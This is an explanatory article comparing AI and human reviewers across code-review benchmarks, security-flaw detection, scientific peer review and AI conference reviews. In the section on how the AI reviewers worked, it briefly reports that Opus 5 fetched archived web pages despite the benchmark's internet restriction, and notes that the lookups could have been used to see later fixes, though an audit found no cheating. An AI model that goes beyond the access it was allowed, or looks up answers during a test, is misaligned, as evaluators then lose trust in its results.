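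Opus 5 named 64.2% of the bugs that had got past human reviewers, so an extra AI review would probably have caught many of them. It also missed 20.4% of the bugs that people caught, so using it in place of those reviewers would have let about a fifth of those bugs through. Neither result is a fair comparison, because the AI gets a fixed task and doesn't get tired, and some of the escaped bugs may have come from reviews in which a colleague barely looked at the code.

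The benchmark leaves out a third group of bugs, those that neither reviewers nor users ever noticed. These could be rare failures, silent errors in results, or bugs in code that few people run. An AI reviewer gets no credit for finding one and no penalty for missing one. Recall on this benchmark therefore covers only bugs that people eventually found. The second list is narrower still, because it includes a bug only if someone filed a written report and a later pull request closed it.

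### Which kinds of bugs each side finds

Yang, He and colleagues also used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the chance of an outcome while holding the others constant. Its results are given as odds ratios. The odds of finding a bug are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, so 1 means no difference. If an AI finds half of the bugs of some kind, its odds are 1. An odds ratio of 2.70 for people relative to the AI would then mean that people find about 73% of those bugs, and a ratio of 0.45 would mean that they find about 31%.

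| Kind of bug | Odds ratio, people compared with AI |
|---|---|
| Affects maintainability | 2.70 |
| Affects reliability (crashes, wrong states) | 0.59 |
| High severity | 0.45 |

People did relatively better on bugs that make the code harder to maintain, and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. The ratios measure how the gap between people and AI varies by type of bug, so they do not mean that people found few of the severe ones.

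Part of this pattern probably comes from the sample. In the regression, a bug counted as "detected" by people if it came from a review thread and "missed" if it came from a later fix. Maintainability problems rarely cause failures that users would report, so few of them are counted as missed, which makes people look good at catching them. Severe bugs that escape review are likely to be noticed and fixed, while minor ones may sit in the code for years, so severe bugs are overrepresented among those that people "missed".

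The AI results don't depend on this, because every model reviewed both halves of the sample. The AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs than less severe ones (odds ratio 1.91) and worse at finding usability bugs than functional ones (odds ratio 0.45). Yang, He and colleagues suspect that training and instructions both direct the models towards high-impact problems.

### Large changes, hidden bugs and company code

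AI reviewers found fewer bugs in larger changes. The odds of finding the bug fell by 41% for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale). A reviewer that finds 60% of bugs in a change of average size would find about 47% in one that is a standard deviation larger. The odds also fell when a change mixed several types of file, such as source code, tests and configuration. They were about half as high for pull requests that fixed a bug as for those that added a feature. The researchers suggest that the AI may concentrate on checking whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. The programming language and the size of the whole project made no significant difference.

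Whether the bug was visible in the diff mattered more than any of these. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when the changed lines alone were enough to spot it as when the reviewer had to read other files, know something about the project or run the program. Among the public bugs, 46.1% were visible in the diff.

Yang, He and colleagues applied the same method to two very large private code bases at one company and produced 800 more tasks. Four of the strongest models performed up to 25.5% worse on these than on the public tasks. Only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the diff, but when the researchers adjusted for visibility, it accounted for just 20% of the gap.

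They attribute some of the rest to knowledge that only the company's engineers have. The company's code bases are also far bigger, averaging over 100,000 source files against about 3,000 for the public projects. Models may also have memorized the public bugs and their fixes, which are on GitHub, whereas the company's code was certainly not in any model's training data. The lower scores are the better guide for a firm that wants to know how an AI reviewer will do on its own code.

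### How the AI reviewers worked

In each step, an AI reviewer in this benchmark issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Reading files and searching took up 75% of the steps, and running code only 8%. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Opus 5's reviews were also longer, with a median of 35 steps compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Running the code sometimes exposed a bug that the other models missed. In yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 ran the new code on real pages and found that the code could read the video's identifier on only two of nine livestream pages. In another project, it installed a development kit and built a small test program to prove that a file was missing from the finished product. Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages for the yt-dlp test, so the benchmark's restriction on internet access was evidently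 incomplete. A reviewer could in principle have looked up a bug's later fix, but an AI-assisted audit of the logs found no cheating.

Most failures happened after the AI had opened the right file. Six of the strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. Opus 5 commented on the right file in 91.9% of reviews and diagnosed the bug correctly in 75%.

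Sometimes the author's words misled the AI. In Selenium, a tool that controls web browsers, the author explained in a code comment and the pull request's description what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, but these cases suggest that AI reviewers too readily accept a description of code as evidence of what the code does.

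### Escaped security flaws and kernel bugs

Newer models have the same difficulty diagnosing security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SecPRBench, a benchmark built from 265 flaws in nine large projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. The researchers traced each flaw to the change that had introduced it. In most cases, they then ran an input that triggers the flaw on the program before the change, after the change, and after the repair. They accepted the case only if the program failed after the change but not before it or after the repair. This is a stronger check than tracing lines through the project's history.

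The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Four were too close to separate statistically: Grok 4.6 (78.1%), GPT-6 Sol (76.2%), GLM 5.3 (74.7%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (74.0%). Human reviewers had missed all 265 flaws, so the study has no human score for comparison. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed, and it missed 4 that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

Combining the models helped only up to a point. The top three together found about 90% of the flaws, but all eight combined found just one more than the top four, and none of them found the other 23. The models tend to miss the same flaws, so adding another AI reviewer is a poor substitute for a different kind of check.

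In 68% of the misses, the AI commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, one change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing at memory that curl frees when a connection closes. All eight models commented on that file, but four reported a memory leak and the GPT models reported a logic error. An author who followed such a comment might change the right line without fixing the flaw. The models also did worse when a flaw's cause was spread over several files, finding about 70% of flaws with one file at fault and under 40% of those with five or more.

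Yang, Yang and colleagues also looked for signs that the models remembered public flaws. For five models, some of the flaws were fixed before the model's training data ended and others after. Four of the five did slightly worse on the later flaws, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Memory may therefore explain little of the gap between public and company code in CRBugBench, although Yang, Yang and colleagues tested different models and a different kind of bug.

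Sashiko's developers ran a simpler test of their AI reviewer for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). They used the last 1,000 kernel changes whose authors had labelled them as fixes for earlier changes. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs. The developers describe this as "already above the human level" in some sense, because human reviewers had missed all of these bugs. Including only missed bugs gives the comparison the same flaw as the 50% figure for people, but to a greater degree.

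False alarms are harder to count. Sashiko's developers estimate from a limited manual check that under 20% of its reports are wrong, and that most of those are debatable. Some kernel developers who used it were less satisfied. LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that David Hildenbrand agreed with another developer's criticism and considered the false-positive rate too high for the tool to be useful. The tool's announcement, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, acknowledges that the project needs better benchmarks, "especially when it comes to false positives".

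### Two benchmarks with much lower scores

AI reviewers look far weaker on two other benchmarks. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 escaped bugs from 11 Python projects, with more than a third from the web framework Django. It is the November 2026 version of the benchmark that traces SWE-bench fixes back to their source. The researchers started with 500 fixes and kept only bugs that a language model judged detectable in review and that they could trace to exactly one pull request.

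Four models reviewed the pull requests: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and two smaller ones that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model reviewed them once in a single pass and once with rounds of self-criticism. The models saw only the description and diff, and could not open other files or run anything. The best two systems found about 33% of the known bugs. With self-criticism, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the severe bugs and 27% of the medium ones, the same tendency as in CRBugBench.

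The ninth reviewer was Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product. On average, the judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the bugs. A comment counts as useful if it makes any valid point, including one about style. A team that judged the product only by whether its comments seemed sensible would not notice how many bugs it missed.

The 78.0% usefulness rate is also much less certain than the 8.1% detection rate. Three LLM judges rated the same Gemini Code Assist comments, and their usefulness rates were 98%, 78% and 58%, but their detection rates were all between 7.5% and 8.6%. The researchers told the judges to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, which favours high usefulness rates. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter judging instructions, its usefulness rate for GPT-5.2's single-pass comments fell from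 82% to 38%, while its detection rate stayed at 26%.

Low precision on these benchmarks is similarly hard to interpret. In the first CR-Bench paper, Pereira and colleagues reported that 3% to 5% of the comments by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini named the known bug. In the second version, GPT-5.2 with self-criticism wrote about 1,600 comments on 174 pull requests that each had one known bug, so its precision could not exceed 11% unless several comments named the same bug.

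c-CRAB, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues that turns human comments into tests, asks a different question: does the AI raise the same concerns as people did? The researchers started with 1,313 human comments and discarded questions, praise and anything else they could not test. They then wrote tests that fail on the original code and pass on the version that followed the comment. Finally, they gave each human comment to a coding agent and kept the test only if the agent's revision passed it. That left 234 tests from 184 pull requests, and a score of 100% for people by construction.

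Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. Together, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. But only 42 of the tests run the code and check its behaviour. The other 192 inspect the source text, for instance for a particular function or type, so a tool that recommends a different but sound solution can fail them.

The tools did best on concerns about correct behaviour and unusual inputs, and worst on documentation and design. On maintainability they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. One human reviewer wanted the author to detect a computing environment the same way the rest of the project did, which a tool that doesn't know the project's conventions is unlikely to suggest. People raised all the problems in c-CRAB during review, so the bias from escaped bugs in CRBugBench doesn't apply. The weak results on maintainability therefore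 support the view that people have a real advantage there.

A tool can score low on c-CRAB and still write useful comments. Two of the researchers read all 92 comments the tools wrote on six of the pull requests and judged 84% useful.

### Why the scores range from 32% to 78%

| Benchmark | Known problems | Best single result | What earned credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecPRBench | 265 escaped security flaws | 78.1% (Grok 4.6) | Any finding explains the cause of the flaw |
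| CRBugBench | 500 bugs people caught, 500 escaped | 71.9% (Claude Opus 5) | One of the top five comments names the bug |
| CR-Bench-v2 | 174 escaped bugs | 33.7% (GPT-5-mini) | Any comment identifies the bug |
| c-CRAB | 234 human review concerns | 32.1% (Claude Code) | Code revised on the AI's advice passes a test |

Model generation seems to be the largest cause of the gap between 71.9% and 33.7%. About 31 points of it come from replacing Opus 5 with GPT-5-mini, and about 8 from leaving out the bugs that people caught. The gap nearly disappears when the same model is compared on the same kind of bug. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench, and in CR-Bench-v2 it found 33.7% with self-criticism or 23.4% in a single pass. GPT-5.6 Sol also had similar results on two benchmarks, naming 51.8% of CRBugBench's escaped bugs in its top ten comments and 55.8% of the flaws in SecPRBench.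 The close agreement is partly luck, since the projects, languages and tools differ, but it suggests that the benchmarks contradict each other less than their headline figures imply.

Escaped bugs are harder for AI reviewers too. All ten models in CRBugBench scored 15 to 23 points lower on them than on bugs that people had caught. A bug that a person caught in review could be found from the pull request and ordinary knowledge of the project, but an escaped bug might not be, even after a filter has removed the ones that look undetectable.

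The rule for what counts as a match can raise or lower a score substantially. SecPRBench gives no credit for identifying the right file with the wrong explanation. If it did, 68% of the misses would become hits, and a reviewer that found half of the flaws would score about 84%. c-CRAB is strict in another way, because it can require the human reviewer's preferred solution, not just the same problem.

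Limits on the number of comments affect some reviewers much more than others. Opus 4.6 writes so few comments that its score barely changes when the limit rises from five to ten, while Opus 5 gains more than 5 points. In c-CRAB, which has no limit, Claude Code wrote 7.3 comments per pull request and Codex wrote 1.8. Both passed 38.1% of the tests that run the code. Claude Code's whole lead came from the tests that inspect the source text, where it passed 30.7% and Codex passed 16.1%.

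## How do AI reviews of scientific papers compare with expert reviews?

A bug in a program often causes a visible failure, which lets researchers trace it back to the review that missed it. Flaws in scientific papers seldom cause such failures, so it is hard to list a paper's defects and count how many a reviewer found. Experts can instead judge each criticism on its merits, whether it came from a person or an AI. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

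### How the scientists rated each criticism

The 82 papers cover the physical sciences (38), biology (30) and health (14), and 73 of them appeared in *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the reviews, and the authors had posted their first submitted versions on Research Square, a preprint site, so the AI reviewers could read the same text as the human ones. For each paper, the team split the first-round reports of up to three human reviewers into separate criticisms by hand. The sample contains no rejected papers, which probably have more serious flaws.

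The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all models from late 2025. Each ran as an agent that could open the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and any submitted code, run programs, and search the web. Kim and colleagues blocked the publisher's websites so that the agents could not look up the finished paper or its reviews, though the models may have seen some of these in training. The prompt limited the models to five criticisms, all of significant problems, and required quotations as evidence.

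The scientists rated papers in their own fields. For each criticism, they answered up to three questions:

1. **Correctness.** Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If there was any slight doubt, the answer was no, and the rating stopped there.
2. **Significance.** Would the point help to improve the paper? A "significant" criticism would. A "marginally significant" one, such as a typo, is worth keeping but does not directly help, and a "not significant" one would be better removed.
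3. **Evidence.** Is the point well supported? Raters answered this only for correct criticisms that were at least marginally significant.

A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, well supported and given the highest rating for significance. After rating all the criticisms of a paper, each scientist also picked the paper's best and worst human reviews, and the study compares the AI reviewers with these two.

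The scientists gave 1,139 ratings to criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers. They judged the criticism correct in 1,066 ratings, at least marginally significant in 900 of those, and well supported in 837 of those 900. Only 544 ratings (48%) were fully positive. The scientists rated significance only for criticisms they judged correct, so a reviewer could make many false claims and still score well on it. The fully positive rate avoids this problem because it counts every criticism.

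### How far the raters agreed

Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms, which came from 27 papers. They agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them, on evidence for 88.0% and on significance for only 59.9%.

Chance could account for much of the high agreement on correctness and evidence. Raters called most criticisms correct, and two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.28 for correctness, implying that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which copes better with lopsided labels and gives 0.82 for correctness, 0.86 for evidence and 0.44 for significance.

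A single verdict of "not correct" is therefore weak evidence, especially for human criticisms, where kappa was 0.12, compared with 0.47 for AI criticisms. Averages over hundreds of criticisms are more dependable, provided that the raters' mistakes do not favour either the human or the AI reviews. But the rating sheet identified the AI reviews, so scientists who distrusted AI or were impressed by it could have let that affect their ratings.

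### Less often correct, more often significant

The table gives averages in which every paper counts equally. Significance runs from 0 to 2.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance, if correct | Well supported | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
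| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong more often than the top-rated human's, by 6 to 10 percentage points. But their correct criticisms were more likely to be significant. Raters called 68% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms significant, compared with 53% of the top-rated human's. GPT-5.2's lead over that human in fully positive criticisms was statistically clear (p = 0.009), while the smaller leads of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro could be chance. All three clearly beat the lowest-rated human on this measure.

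GPT-5.2's lead depends mainly on significance, the question on which the raters agreed least. Its evidence score probably benefited from the prompt, which made the AI reviewers quote the relevant passages, while human reviewers write as they like. The correctness question may have worked against the AI reviewers, because one wrong or unclear part was enough to fail a main point and their long, detailed claims gave raters more to object to.

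The scientists also compared whole reviews, and judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases. The other two models' reviews matched or exceeded the top-rated human's in just over 30%.

### What the five-criticism limit does

Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and AI reviews 4.2, partly because the AI reviewers were limited to five. The limit probably helps the AI reviewers on any measure that uses percentages, although Kim and colleagues describe it as "a stricter bar for AI". A reviewer who may report only a few problems, and is told to leave out minor ones, will tend to have a higher share of significant criticisms than human reviewers, who had no reason to leave out a typo or a small request.

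The result reverses when we count fully positive criticisms. Across the study's 109 sets of ratings, the top-rated human wrote an average of 10.4 criticisms per paper, of which 5.0 were fully positive. GPT-5.2 wrote 4.1, of which 2.4 were fully positive. The top-rated human review gave authors about twice as many fully positive criticisms, but also 5.5 weaker ones to read, compared with 1.7 from GPT-5.2. An author preparing a revision might therefore prefer the human review, while an editor short of time might prefer GPT-5.2's. The test would have been fairer if the human reviewers had been asked to name their five most important points.

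Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared reviews without a limit. They had GPT-5 and two freely downloadable models review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses that ICLR's human reviewers had pointed out, while a single human reviewer raised 27% of the weaknesses that the other human reviewers had pointed out. For *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33% and 14%.

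Most of this advantage came from GPT-5 raising more concerns. When the researchers counted only as many concerns per AI review as a human typically raised, GPT-5 did about as well as a person. Their measure excludes concerns that no human raised, so it cannot show whether GPT-5's extra concerns were new insights or false alarms.

### How much AI and human reviews overlap

Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms. It was right on 92.7% of 164 pairs that people had labelled, and the team corrected the results for its error rate.

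About 74% of AI criticisms matched a point in at least one human review, and 26% (95% confidence interval 16% to 35%) matched none. Raters judged 81.8% of the unmatched criticisms correct, compared with 84.4% of the matched ones, so the new points were not mostly hallucinations. Raters considered them a little less important, placing 57.6% of the correct ones in the highest class of significance, compared with 63.5% for matched criticisms.

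An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a given human reviewer's criticisms of a paper, about the same share as a second human reviewer (25.8%). Crupi and colleagues' study of code review, in which ChatGPT repeated 10% of the human reviewers' points, did not include a comparison between human reviewers. In peer review, at least, low overlap with one person's comments is normal and does not mean the AI review is poor.

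For 64.2% of human criticisms, the AI reviewer had also criticised that part of the paper, compared with 43.8% for a second human. However, the AI and human complaints about the same part often differed. *Nature* reviewers cover many fields, but the pattern is similar in machine learning. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews of 300 ICLR submissions and found that AI reviewers more often complained of too few comparisons with existing methods, while people more often raised computing costs.

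AI reviewers made similar criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. When two different AI models reviewed a paper, 20.9% of the possible pairs of criticisms were similar, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. For example, all three models questioned a paper on simulating atoms for comparing its own model, trained on 133 examples, with a rival trained on 133,500.

The sixfold gap overstates the difference because short reviews have fewer possible pairs. If two reviewers share two criticisms and each wrote nine, 2 of the 81 possible pairs match, or 2.5%. If each wrote four, 2 of 16 match, or 12.5%. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms per review gives a rough correction. By this estimate, a human criticism had about 0.3 counterparts in another human's review and an AI criticism had about 0.9 in another AI's, which is still a threefold difference.

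To see what the repetition would cost an editor, Kim and colleagues simulated panels of three reviewers, using the 53 papers that had three human and three AI reviews:

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Raised by only one and fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 human, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
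| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI did not lower the score on this measure, and it gave authors fewer comments to read. Replacing all three cut the number of useful, distinct points by more than half. However, the measure puts AI panels at a disadvantage because it ignores any point that two reviewers both make. If all three models found a paper's most serious flaw, that flaw would add nothing to the last column.

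### The missing calibration and the submitted code

The scientists also left written comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted those about AI reviewers into 16 kinds of weakness (260 comments) and 6 kinds of strength (132). Five weaknesses account for 189 of the 260:

- The AI did not know what the field treats as normal (54).
- It made excessive or irrelevant demands (46).
- It reported something as missing that the paper contained (37).
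- The three AI reviewers repeated one another (28).
- The review was vague, long-winded or gave the authors nothing to act on (24).

In the two largest groups, the AI usually had its facts right but treated the problem as more serious than a specialist would. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 called a set of statistical models in agricultural ecology weak because the factors of interest explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The rater, who found 36% impressive, wrote, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" The raters' comments describe only AI reviewers, so they do not show how often human reviewers make the same mistakes.

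An AI reviewer can wrongly report that something is missing, as happened with a paper on future air pollution in China. The paper used projections from a collection of climate models called CMIP6, which tend to underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised the paper for not correcting this bias, quoting a sentence about how future concentrations were calculated that did not mention a correction. But another part of the paper described a calibration procedure, with its own equation, that adjusted the modelled values to match measurements from 2012 to 2017. The rater gave the line numbers and marked the criticism as factually wrong.

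The quotation was genuine, but one sentence cannot prove that something is absent from a whole paper, because the AI would have had to read and remember all of it. Kim and colleagues blame limited memory, because an agent that has taken in too much material replaces earlier parts with a summary and can lose details. That is plausible, but it may not be the only cause. Gemini 3.0 Pro can take in about five times as much text at once as Claude Opus 4.5, yet it reported that a paper on brain scanning did not describe its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, but without a subheading.

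One of the AI reviewers' clearest strengths was reading the submitted code. One paper used neural networks to calculate how electrons behave in solids. Its central formula multiplied two determinants (numbers calculated from a grid of values), one for each direction of electron spin. GPT-5.2 noticed that the formula gave both determinants the same label and that the paper's step-by-step algorithm multiplied two identical ones. It then opened the code and found that the program could use either separate determinants for each spin or a single one for all the electrons, so a reader could not tell which method had produced the results. No other reviewer, human or AI, checked this. The rater was impressed and admitted to not regularly reading code in reviews because it takes too long.

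A paper's code can also reveal that a result is unreliable. In a paper on predicting how proteins interact, GPT-5.2 found that the program used the test data to decide which version of the model to keep. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it is tested on data that helped select it. The rater confirmed the problem.

Raters did not always check claims about code themselves. At least six of the 28 comments about code reading come from scientists who had asked another AI to verify the claim or said they had not read all the code. Some of the "correct" verdicts on code are therefore less independent than the rest.

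### PeerReview Bench: precision against recall

Because the expert ratings were expensive, Kim and colleagues turned them into an automatic test, PeerReview Bench. It uses 78 of the papers, along with the human criticisms that the experts had rated fully positive, about 10 per paper. Recall is the share of these criticisms that an AI reviewer also raises. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's own criticisms that an AI judge rates fully positive.

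| AI reviewer | Limit | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 4.4 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 | 4.2 | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | none | 11.1 | 59.8% | 45.4% | 51.7 |

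With a limit of five criticisms, the models traded precision against recall. GPT-5.4 wrote few criticisms and missed almost three-quarters of the experts' points, but the judge accepted nearly all the criticisms it wrote. The Claude models found more of the experts' points but also made more weak criticisms. Five criticisms can seldom cover more than half of a list of ten, so the limit lowered recall overall.

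Raising GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to 15 increased its recall by 16 points without reducing its precision. It had not been using all five, which suggests that the limit influenced its threshold for reporting a problem.

The precision figures on PeerReview Bench look too high. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, but its precision on the benchmark was 88.9%. The corresponding figures were 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used new reviews, but that is unlikely to explain such large and uneven increases.

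The AI judge is a more likely cause. When the team tested GPT-5.4 as a judge, it accepted 13 criticisms that both experts had rejected, and an AI had written 10 of them. Precise technical wording seems to have persuaded it. In one case, it accepted the claim that a paper's method was mathematically impossible, although the paper used a correction that dealt with the problem.

### AI reviews of 22,977 conference papers

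All of these comparisons used papers that people had already reviewed. The AAAI-26 conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tried AI reviews on papers still awaiting a decision. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The AI did not replace any human reviewers. All the AI reviews were ready in under a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

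The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked in steps:

1. It converted each PDF into text with readable equations and tables, because early trials had shown that GPT-5 misread these in the PDF alone.
2. GPT-5 examined the paper in five separate stages: story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage had access to the findings of the earlier ones. GPT-5 could run Python code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when judging significance.
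3. It combined the findings into a draft review.
4. It reread the draft against the paper, looking for unsupported claims and factual errors, and then wrote the final version.

A smaller model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to an author's identity, and people read the reviews it flagged. The team also checked 1,356 references in 100 of the reviews and found only one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

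The AI reviews gave no score and no recommendation to accept or reject. AI scores would probably have been misleading, because a model can list many faults in a paper and still rate it too highly. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, human reviewers gave ICLR submissions an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the two downloadable models gave 7.9. GPT-5's scores tended to rise and fall with the human scores (a correlation of 0.62), but the other two models' scores had almost no relation to them.

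### Errors inserted into published papers

Biswas and colleagues also tested how many planted errors the system could find. They had GPT-5.4 insert errors into the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered papers with one error each. The errors were of five types, matching the five stages of the review. Another model judged whether each review had pointed out the planted error, and people unanimously agreed with 39 of the 40 verdicts they checked. The researchers compared the system with a single prompt that asked GPT-5 for a review without the separate stages.

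| Type of error | Errors | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system found about 50% more errors than the single prompt. It did worst on significance, partly because the final review left out errors that the significance stage had found. That stage detected 53.3% of significance errors on its own.

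Two people independently inspected a random 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 were valid errors that a review should mention. They considered 9 too minor and disagreed about 4. Both accepted 6 of the 7 correctness errors, but only 3 of the 7 presentation errors and 3 of the 7 significance errors. A reviewer who sensibly skipped the trivial errors would score lower, so the scores for correctness and story are the most informative.

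The test shows that the stages help, but not whether the system beats people, because no human reviewers took it. It also measures only recall, with no penalty for wrong criticisms, so a system that goes through a paper five times may find more errors partly because it makes more criticisms.

### What people preferred, and what their answers cannot show

The organisers invited authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee decisions to rate the reviews. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, and human reviews did better on three. The differences in average rating that Biswas and colleagues report are:

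| Criterion | Better rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | AI | 0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Was thorough | AI | 0.48 |
| Did not overemphasise minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Did not make technical errors itself | Human | 0.22 |
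| Did not make wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

Human reviews did better on criteria related to false alarms and nitpicks. Similarly, the scientists in Kim's study found AI criticisms less often correct. In the written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Nitpicking and excessive length were also common complaints.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

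These answers come from people who chose to respond, and those with strong feelings about AI, in either direction, were probably more likely to do so. Authors gave only 575 responses about AI reviews, at most one for every 40 papers.

The two sets of responses also came from different groups. Reviewers and committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors gave 65% of those about human reviews. The table therefore partly compares authors with committee members. Authors have more reason to resent a review, particularly one that recommends rejection, and the AI reviews made no recommendation. Authors also favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did, which could mean that it helped them more or that they were annoyed with their human reviewers.

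The survey's main limitation is that it recorded people's opinions of the reviews. Some respondents agreed that the AI "accurately identified technical errors", but nobody checked those errors against the papers. Authors can often recognise a false claim about their own work, but a committee member who has only skimmed the paper may not, and a long, confidently worded review can seem more accurate than it is.

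A preference also does not show that the reviews improved any decision. Only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. An error that the authors, the human reviewers and the AI all missed would not have lowered anyone's rating.

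## Who finds more of the known errors in documents?

Some documents come with a list of known errors, so researchers can count how many each checker finds instead of relying on expert ratings. The AAAI-26 test of inserted errors scored only AI systems, but several tests on medical texts and contracts also scored doctors, radiologists or lawyers. AI scores on known errors range from almost zero to 96%, depending on the type of document and who made the list.

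### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects contain text files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tell coding agents which commands to run and which conventions to follow. A wrong line can change what an agent does throughout the project, and no compiler or automated test will catch it. Yang, He and Zhou examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 popular GitHub projects. Nobody made a substantive comment on the change in 71.9% of the pull requests.

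When human reviewers commented, they often asked for something that was missing. Of the 1,912 human concerns in the researchers' test, drawn from 446 pull requests, 648 (34%) were about a rule, prerequisite or example missing from the file. Roughly 550 were about errors in the file, such as a false statement, a command that would not run or an outdated instruction. Spelling and layout made up 19.0% of the comments AI reviewers wrote on such files in practice, compared with 2.8% of human comments.

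Yang, He and Zhou then ran three AI review tools on the 446 pull requests: OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each tool could read the whole project but not the web. Two people judged whether each AI review raised each human concern, and accepted a match only if they could quote the passage that raised it. The table groups the concerns more broadly than the researchers did and counts a few of them in two rows.

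| What the human reviewer said | Concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
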